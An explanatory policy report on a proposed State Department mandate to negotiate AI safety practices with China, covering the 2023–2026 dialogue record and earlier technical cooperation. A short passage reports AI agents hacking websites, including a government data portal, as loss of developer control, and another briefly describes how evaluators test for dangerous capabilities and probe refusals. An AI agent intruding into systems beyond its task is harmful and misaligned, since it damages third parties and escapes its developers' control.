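# A State Department mandate to negotiate AI safety practices with China

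## The task and the two governments

A mandate is a legal or presidential instruction that gives a department a task. It can come with money, deadlines and reporting duties. This one would direct the State Department to promote responsible AI development with China and to negotiate best-practice agreements. These are understandings between governments, usually without legal force, on how developers should test, secure and oversee AI. Bills before Congress would create such a duty. American and Chinese officials have already begun to talk about AI, and the Treasury Department, rather than the State Department, leads on the American side.

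### Why two rivals would discuss AI safety

Neither government treats the other as a friend on AI. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the chip rule, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The case for talks therefore has to rest on harms that neither government can keep out alone.

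One such harm is misuse by groups that answer to no government. AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times, lists the hacking of infrastructure and help with biological weapons among the concerns the two countries share. If developers in one country test their models and fix what they find, but a developer in the other releases a comparable model untested, a terrorist group will use the untested one. A pathogen made with that model's help could then spread across borders. A promise to keep terrorists away from biological weapons may change little, since each government already has every reason to do so. An exchange of testing methods could do more, because a government that wants to catch a dangerous model may not know how.

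Loss of control over AI agents crosses borders even more easily. An agent is a program that carries out tasks online by itself, browsing the web and writing and running code. Its developers lose control when it does things that nobody asked for and they cannot promptly stop it. This has already happened. OpenAI, a leading American developer, acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The same accident at a Chinese ministry would become a diplomatic crisis.

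Talks look most useful for preventing one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, nobody knows how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The defenders would see an intrusion from the rival's territory, and in the first hours a runaway agent may leave much the same traces as a team of state hackers. The government under suspicion may know no more than the victim does, because the agent belongs to a private company. Better defences at home would not supply the missing information, which has to come from the other side and be believable. Bessent gave preventing such a mistake as a purpose of the talks in his speech of 10 November, saying he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding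 between our two systems" (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more room to approve these discussions. If Chan is right, a smaller lead could leave Trump less room to approve them.

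### Frontier models, evaluations and "responsible AI"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and plan a holiday, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Governments concentrate on these models because new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear in them first. The definition changes as the technology advances, which makes it hard to write into an agreement. A fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training, goes out of date, while a text that covers only "the most capable models" leaves each government to decide which of its own companies' products count. Control over a model also depends on how its developer releases it. A developer that sells access can cut a customer off, but nobody can recall a model once its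 weights, the numbers that training produces, have been published.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers can ask it questions written by specialists and compare its answers with the specialists' own. They can also give one group of beginners the model and another group only the internet, set both the same harmless laboratory task, and see whether the group with the model does better. In either case they also try to get past the model's refusals, since a model that declines may still have the knowledge. To test behaviour, they can place an agent in a closed copy of a computer network and record whether it follows its instructions. A bad result is stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety, because the testers may have missed a request that would have worked.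 The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for this work in the US government. No general federal order requires developers to submit their models. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* describes an executive order by Trump that asks firms to voluntarily hand over models for security review before release.

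"Responsible AI" is harder, because the two governments use "responsible" to describe different things. Under President Joe Biden, American officials mostly used it to describe the conduct of people who build and use AI. FedScoop's *State Department officials say they're trying to set the tone globally* recounts a Biden-era Senate hearing where the department's chief data and AI officer, Matthew Graviss, promised to promote "responsible AI globally" and to lead by example. The department had a responsible AI officer and had just released a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, joined by just over 40 other countries. Nathaniel Fick, then the ambassador in charge of its cyber and digital bureau, told the senators that he had no "naive illusion" that adversaries would comply with American norms. A broad coalition would at least leave them outside it. Responsible AI was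 thus a standard to agree on with friends and hold against rivals, and a mandate to pursue it with China would use the phrase differently.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 scorned "vague 'codes of conduct'" from international efforts. In its talk of China, the administration has come closest to the older idea with Bessent's wish to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

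Chinese officials use "responsible" mainly to describe states. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether a dialogue with the United States could be a sufficient framework for the whole world. He said that China takes "a constructive and responsible part" in global AI governance, with the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments are closer on substance. Xi told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), and in Shenzhen in November he asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. They therefore have much more to discuss on misuse and human control than on who should write the world's rules.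 A mandate to promote "responsible AI development" that doesn't define the term would leave diplomats to find out which meaning their counterparts intend.

The two governments differ even on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which his administration uses for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term. Chinese official texts still use "AI".

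### Who does what in Washington and Beijing

In an ordinary negotiation, the State Department does much of its work before talks begin. Its officials draft a position and clear it with other departments that have a stake. Its lawyers check whether the proposed wording would create a legal duty. The embassy in the other capital delivers the proposal and reports how officials there received it. During the talks, the department leads or staffs the delegation, and its linguists compare the two language versions, because a single verb can decide whether a promise is binding. Afterwards, it sends the texts of international agreements to Congress and raises complaints if the other side falls short. US law also requires other departments to consult the Secretary of State before they conclude an international agreement, so the State Department has some part even when another department leads. For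 an agreement on evaluations, it would have to borrow testers from CAISI.

The White House decides whether talks happen and what the United States may offer. The National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, settles disputes between departments. Treasury normally handles sanctions and international finance. Commerce controls exports, including chips, and houses CAISI.

In 2026, practice has departed somewhat from this chart. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Bloomberg's report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He took on the AI dialogue as part of that job. The November chip rule was issued under the Commerce Department's name, but Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The president's choice of person has mattered more than which department usually handles a subject,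 and a law giving the AI talks to the State Department would go against that pattern.

The State Department's leadership has also been cautious. At an Atlantic Council event in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies". He saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries against cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not yet decided how to do so. He was speaking mainly about partners and did not propose talks with China.

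On the Chinese side the main bodies are these:

- The Communist Party leadership under Xi sets the line on AI and on the United States.
- The State Council is the cabinet, and one of its vice premiers, He Lifeng, leads the AI dialogue for China.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China on AI governance, above all at the United Nations.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles trade talks with the United States.
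- The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and the AI services that companies offer to the public.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with industrial policy and technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers research.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.
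- The People's Liberation Army has its own office for dealing with the Pentagon.

### From an exchange of views to a treaty

Governments can end a negotiation with anything from a conversation to a treaty. A hypothetical commitment to test, before release, whether AI models can help with biological weapons illustrates the difference.

| Result | How the commitment might read | What stands behind it |
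|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | "The two sides discussed tests for help with biological weapons." | Nothing, since nobody has promised anything |
| Joint statement | "Both governments believe that developers should test frontier models for help with biological weapons before release." | Reputation |
| Memorandum | "Each side intends to encourage its developers to run these tests, and will name an office to answer questions about them." | Reputation, plus officials with a routine |
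| Executive agreement | "Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory run these tests before release." | A duty under international law |
| Treaty | The same "shall", often with articles on verification (gathering evidence that the other side is keeping its word) and on withdrawal | The same duty, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present |

Joint statements are normally non-binding, meaning they create political expectations but no duty under international law. Memoranda are often non-binding too, but one full of "shall" may be binding whatever its title, so careful drafters who want to avoid that write "intend" instead. An executive agreement is a binding agreement that the United States makes without the Senate's advice and consent. China is as entitled to performance under an executive agreement as under a treaty, so the difference between the two is a matter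 of American politics.

The results of September 2026 fall at the loose end of this range. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents the White House text alongside the Chinese State Council's. In both, the purpose of the new dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", but one text uses "SI" and the other "AI".

An even looser understanding is the one Bessent announced on 20 November, that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two defence establishments are preparing a memorandum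 on crisis communication, and their working group first met on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An arms control treaty for AI would be the tightest form of agreement, but Chan thinks one is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A more binding agreement also requires more at home. The American government could sign the joint statement in the table now, because the statement only expresses a belief. The executive agreement uses the words "shall ensure", and as long as federal review before release is voluntary, the president would be promising conduct that he may have no power to compel. The agreement would also have to define how much assistance counts as "help" and whether "release" covers a model that a company uses only internally. The state-linked Chinese outlet Yuyuan Tantian raised the same problem of definition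 in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). It argued that the two sides first need a shared definition of a "major risk", without which later coordination would have no basis.

### The position in December 2026

The two governments hold a dialogue on AI, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng held the first session in September during the two countries' trade consultations, as the Chinese commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The presidents endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit days later and agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.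 Bessent remains the main public voice on the American side, and the bills that would give the State Department a formal duty are still pending. Trump told Fox News that he expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian outlet aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

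## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023

The dialogue that began in September 2026 is the second attempt by the two governments to hold regular talks on AI. Biden and Xi started the first in 2023, and it lapsed after a single session.

Most of what the two sides have agreed since then is recorded only in separate accounts. After leaders meet, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the White House sometimes adds a fact sheet listing the results. Each side chooses the content and wording of its own account, whereas both must approve every word of a joint statement. Where the American and Chinese accounts match, the agreement is fairly secure. A point that appears in only one may be something that one leader raised and the other let pass.

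### Talks under Biden, 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi discussed AI in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for government experts from both countries to meet and address the risks of advanced AI systems. Chinese officials later spoke of carrying out the consensus the two leaders had reached in San Francisco, so both sides treated the point as settled, though the agreement committed them only to hold a meeting.

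The experts met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, and the State Department co-led the American delegation. Each side explained its government's approach to AI safety and risk management. The Americans argued that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if people are to benefit from it, and they complained about its misuse, including by China. The complaint probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips.

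The two countries also differed on who should write international AI rules. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, and wanted the rules to be based on broad agreement rather than the wishes of a few countries. The Americans spoke of building a "global consensus" and avoided stronger words such as "rules" and "standards".

Afterwards the Americans described the talks as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described them as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Geopolitechs nevertheless considers it meaningful that two such rivals could discuss AI safety calmly. That is fair for a first meeting, though a first meeting has little value unless another follows. Both delegations said they wanted to go on talking, and the two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place.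 The White House statement on Geneva had given no date for another meeting. Biden left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks. Its dealings with China over AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

The United States and China made their one promise about conduct of the Biden years in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held their last meeting as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs argues that this was in effect the first time American and Chinese leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

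The promise covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not conventional weapons. It also leaves out AI systems that sort warning data or recommend a response, although an officer with a few minutes to judge a machine's warning may have little control over what happens next. Neither government is known to have explained how it would show the other that it was complying. Its wording may still be useful to later negotiators because a Chinese leader has already accepted it.

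### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The Chinese government was the one that announced a result on AI from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from CGTN, China's state broadcaster. Guo described the purpose broadly, saying that China and the United States, as the two major AI powers, should work together on developing and governing AI so that it serves human progress and the common good of the international community.

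The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American account came from television interviews. When a Fox News presenter asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump said, "That could be." He wanted some guardrails, he said, but they were hard to propose while the countries were competing. He spent more of his answer on the size of the American lead.

Bessent was more definite on CNBC, saying that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models. He linked the need for it to how fast American models were improving. He said Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had been a sudden jump in ability, and he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He also stressed that American companies had cooperated voluntarily with their own government and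 that he did not want to stifle innovation.

Guo's version therefore had formal status but almost no content. Bessent described a concrete aim, keeping dangerous models away from groups that no government controls, but no White House announcement confirmed it. The two versions are compatible, since a dialogue on development and governance could easily cover terrorists' access to models. They suggest different purposes, though, as Bessent wanted a security arrangement and Guo presented the dialogue as a service to the whole world.

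The two sides did not meet for another four months. On 7 September a reporter from the French news agency AFP asked another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, whether AI talks would take place in the coming weeks, perhaps in mid-September. Mao said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to 凤凰网, the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. The talks opened on 20 September.

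### New York and Washington, September 2026

He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met in New York on 20 September for trade consultations. Xinhua, China's state news agency, ended its report with a single sentence on AI, which said the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". China Daily published the report as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

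Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 adds that the two teams discussed the risks and public benefits of AI, agreed to set up the channel and planned another round for the last quarter of the year. If that account is right, the presidents mainly confirmed in Washington what their deputies had settled in New York.

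On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry described the New York exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had held one in Geneva two years earlier. The commerce ministry was most likely counting only sessions held alongside the trade talks, whereas the foreign ministry had led for China in Geneva. Restarting the count also meant that neither government had to explain what had happened to the earlier series.

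Xi was in Washington for a three-day summit that week. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's foreign ministry issued its own account. The two texts are nearly identical on AI. Each provides for a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese account put it in November. The close match suggests that negotiators drafted the wording together, which makes these the firmest commitments in the record. They still lack detail. The White House text does not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

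The two accounts conflict on the name. The White House reported agreement on "super intelligence," but the Chinese text uses "AI." Xi may have accepted that the Americans would use their own term, but nothing in the Chinese wording suggests that he agreed to use it himself. The disagreement does little harm while the two sides are only exchanging views, but the drafters of a joint text would have to settle it.

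Washington wants the AI dialogue to stand alone, while Beijing treats it as one part of a larger effort that includes other countries. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed talks with China but warned that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), but insisted at the same briefing that the main work belongs at the United Nations.

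Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails, saying in September that he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, CBS News reported. Analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, and the record since Woodside does not support a stronger claim.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent set out the American agenda at a New York dinner for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. Most of what he said about AI restated the September results, but he added that the American side "expect[s]" to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release. This was a forecast of the talks rather than a result of them, and China has published no matching commitment.

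At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called 2026 a landmark year because the two presidents had exchanged visits within six months. He asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and to manage their differences. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he mentioned science and technology as a field for cooperation, but Bessent made all the specific AI proposals in that report.

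The Yuyuan Tantian article carried by 华尔街见闻 had set out the Chinese agenda earlier. It cites people involved in China's negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would take up concrete questions in November. The article suggests three: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that would give more countries a voice.

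Only incident reporting appears on both agendas. The third Chinese item is close to what Kratsios had ruled out in September. The Chinese list does not include testing before release, but the two sides could arrive at it by grading risks, since a model cannot be graded without testing. A negotiator seeking an early agreement on best practices might do well to start there.

Friction increased in the days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the United States signed an agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao whether the agreement would affect the presidents' meeting. She answered that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication. Both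 governments kept the dispute separate from the summit, as they did with the tightening of American chip controls that same day.

### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He also said that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. These comments were warmer than those he made in May and September. He did not say what the guardrails would be, and at the summit he spoke against any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

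Bessent gave details of the understanding on CNBC the next day, but his wording varied. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement.

Each wording would produce a different rule. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that selects its own target, and perhaps a program that schedules supply flights. A rule about only the launch of a major operation would let a commander order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. Anyone writing the understanding down would have to choose between them, and Bessent's interview doesn't show which one Xi meant.

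Xinhua's account differs again. Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to head off security risks from AI and to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted by the Indian news site Rediff (2026). This wording doesn't mention the armed forces, and it describes a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described an agreement between the two men. It is consistent with Bessent's version, since keeping AI under human control would presumably mean involving a human in military decisions, but it doesn't confirm that version. Xi had spoken of human control in much the same way in September, so the remark looks like a standing Chinese position rather than a new military commitment.

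Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research centre, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. He agreed with the idea behind the understanding but warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans. The Lima sentence has the same weakness, because a human can be "involved" by approving, in a few seconds, a plan that no human had time to examine.

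The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued in Shenzhen that day does not mention AI. Its four points, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials before international courts, and nuclear risk. On nuclear risk, the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue, but gave no date for it.

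The Lima promise on human control would have fit naturally in the nuclear point. Its absence is only weak evidence that Trump or Xi has lost interest in the idea, since a three-way text also needed Russia's consent. Even so, no joint text or fact sheet from Shenzhen is known to contain the understanding that Bessent described, and the closest Chinese wording is Xinhua's. Each country would find it hard to hold the other to a promise that exists only in an American official's television interview.

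### The exchange due by November, and the Miami meeting

The second session of the dialogue was due to take place on 27 November. According to 聯合新聞網, both sides had confirmed the date, and officials were preparing the agenda, participant list and topics as part of the trade consultations, partly online and partly in person. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, appeared with a caption that still placed the next round in November, so the Shenzhen summit, which had ended five days earlier, evidently did not count as that round. The article argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's proposal on testing.

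Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed, and no participant list, readout or result is known. If it followed the September pattern, He and Bessent would have led it. The lack of official confirmation beforehand is weak evidence that it did not happen, because Mao had declined to confirm the New York talks less than two weeks before they opened. Silence afterwards would be stronger evidence, since Xinhua mentioned the New York exchange within a day and the commerce ministry described it within four. A session that produced even a small agreement on testing or incidents would probably have received at least as much public reporting. A postponement could also have gone unannounced, as the lapse of the Geneva series did.

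The presidents have another chance to agree on AI at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Trade may take up much of the meeting. The planned cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce both seem likely to wait until then, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. By early December, neither government was known to have announced a new AI commitment for the summit.

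Talks between the two militaries have continued. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to reduce unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington, Beijing revealed that the two sides are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress has been slow, partly because members of the Trump administration disagree about it. The memorandum could one day include a rule on human control of military AI, but its reported subject is accidents, and nothing public connects it with what Bessent described after Shenzhen.

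### Each commitment and its text

None of the commitments that the two governments have made on AI since 2023 is known to bind either of them under international law.

| Commitment | Form | Source | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring government experts together on AI risk (Woodside, November 2023) | Affirmation by the two leaders | White House | Yes, in an American statement |
| Go on talking about AI risk (Geneva, May 2024) | Statements of intent, one from each side | White House; Geopolitechs | Yes, in separate readouts |
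| Keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Affirmation by the two leaders | Geopolitechs | Yes, in a White House announcement |
| Hold a dialogue between governments (Beijing, May 2026) | Agreement between the leaders, announced by China | CGTN | Only a Chinese briefing at the time |
| Exchange views on risks and benefits in the new dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Parallel statements | Stan; The Straits Times | Yes, one from each government |
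| Set up an incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Parallel statements | Stan; The Straits Times | Yes, one from each government, with no definition of an incident in the American text |
| Hold the next exchange by November 2026 (Washington, September 2026) | Parallel statements | Stan; The Straits Times | Yes for the promise; no known account of the session |
| Exchange best practices for testing models before release (Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026) | American expectation | The Straits Times | Only Bessent's prepared remarks |
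| Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Spoken understanding, on Bessent's account | AsiaOne; VOA | None known |
| Prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Proposal by Xi to Trump | Rediff | Only Xinhua's account |

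## Lessons from earlier US-China technology and safety cooperation

The United States and China had cooperated on technical matters for decades before their officials first met about AI. Their weapons scientists worked together on guarding plutonium and uranium, and their presidents exchanged a promise about hacking, but both arrangements broke down. An agreement on scientific research and cooperation on aviation safety have lasted much longer, through some of the same quarrels. The State Department set the limits of the weapons scientists' exchanges and negotiated the latest renewal of the research agreement, so these cases also show what diplomats can do when other departments have the expertise.

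### The weapons laboratories, 1994 to 1998

Physicists started the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists, and diplomats approved them later. In July 1978, a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist in the delegation, spent about the next 15 years arranging visits between the two groups. This history comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes.

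In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, wrote to the Energy Department, which owns the American weapons laboratories, asking it to set up scientific contacts with China to support arms control. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, dates the lab-to-lab programme from that letter. Hecker objects that the letter mostly authorised contacts that scientists had been building for more than a decade.

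Einhorn used his letter to limit what Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia could work on with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. At first, they could cooperate only on arms control and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The State Department chaired a group from six parts of the government that reviewed the work. Hecker had wanted wider scientific cooperation and found the supervision stifling. The Energy Department paid most of the American costs, and no money went to China.

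The main project concerned material protection, control and accounting, the practices a nuclear site uses to prevent theft and detect missing material. Guards, fences and alarms protect against outsiders, but an employee who takes a few grams at a time may never set off an alarm. Staff therefore also measure the material that enters, leaves and stays, and compare the totals with the records. Sandia ran a two-week course in Beijing in 1997 on designing physical defences. In the summer of 1998 the two sides opened a model storage vault at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre. *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch, 2002) lists motion detectors, hand-shape readers, radiation detectors at the doors, bar codes and tamper-resistant seals among the equipment. The Americans supplied most of the equipment, and the Chinese provided the building,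 the fence and the instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it.

None of this helps anyone design a warhead, and both sides were wary of work that came closer. In the early 1980s the Americans refused a Chinese request for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the 1990s the Chinese institute that had analysed the country's nuclear tests declined a joint study of seismic signals from mining, because the data might have helped the Americans calculate the power of past Chinese tests. The Chinese also kept a nuclear test secret from Hecker, who learned only later that his hosts had carried it out in the same week of October 1994 that they received him at their main site.

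Busch found that the programme ended before it could bring significant improvements to China's working nuclear facilities, and plans to install similar systems there stalled. The Americans benefited more from what they learned. In August 1997, 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours from Sichuan to Beijing for a workshop on controlling nuclear exports. According to Prindle, the American embassy valued the event as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex.

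Espionage allegations ended the programme. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. A committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox, a Republican, later concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously and released a declassified version on 25 May 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. The committee also alleged that the presence of Chinese scientists at the laboratories made it easier for China to target American weapons scientists for secrets, in a passage reproduced in Di Capua (1999), *The Cox Report and the US - China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*.

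The evidence that China stole warhead information is much better than the evidence that the exchanges caused the theft. Hecker reports that a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, which had probably speeded up its own work. The panel also saw potential value in the scientific contacts and asked for a separate assessment of them. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore and so was not a neutral party, replied that officials and laboratories had recognised the risk from the start and taken steps to manage it, and that the Cox committee never discussed those steps. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique to which he contributed, states that no report had presented evidence of Chinese visitors abusing their access. Busch adds that investigators cleared the programme of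 involvement. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee listed losses without weighing them against what the United States had gained.

These distinctions made no difference at the time. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to propose a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the Chinese weapons programme, wanted the letter to say that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks persuaded the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Chinese had a personal reason to insist, because many people in China had read about the Cox Report and come to believe that their celebrated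 weapons pioneers had copied American work. The weapons laboratories never resumed the programme. Chinese and Russian weapons scientists kept working together, while the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese complex.

The scandal permanently closed the channel between warhead designers, but work with China's civilian institutes recovered, and they could eventually do much of the same security work. American specialists helped secure radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a nuclear security training centre with American equipment opened in Beijing in 2016. *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (Stone, 2017) describes how scientists from the two countries spent a decade preparing to replace the weapons-grade uranium in a research reactor in Ghana. They flew the old fuel back to China in August 2017. The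 Energy Department also obtained an exception to American law to send the Beijing centre a small amount of plutonium for calibrating its instruments.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

When Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2015, each promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that steals intellectual property to gain an unfair economic edge, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *FireEye research targets cyber espionage operating out of China* (2016). The promise did not cover spying on governments. The two sides also arranged regular ministerial meetings on cybercrime and a contact line for problems. The pledge was non-binding and did not rely on joint work, and neither country agreed to let the other inspect anything.

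Outsiders could still see some of the results. Security companies that investigate break-ins for clients learn to recognise repeat intruders by their tools and servers. FireEye, an American security company, was following 72 groups it suspected of working from China. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a fall of 90 per cent in two years and cited security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

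FireEye had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese hacking. According to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*, the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million and explained that cleaning up after an attack had become a smaller and shorter job. But its count covered only the intrusions it could detect, so a group that had learned to hide better would have looked like one that had stopped.

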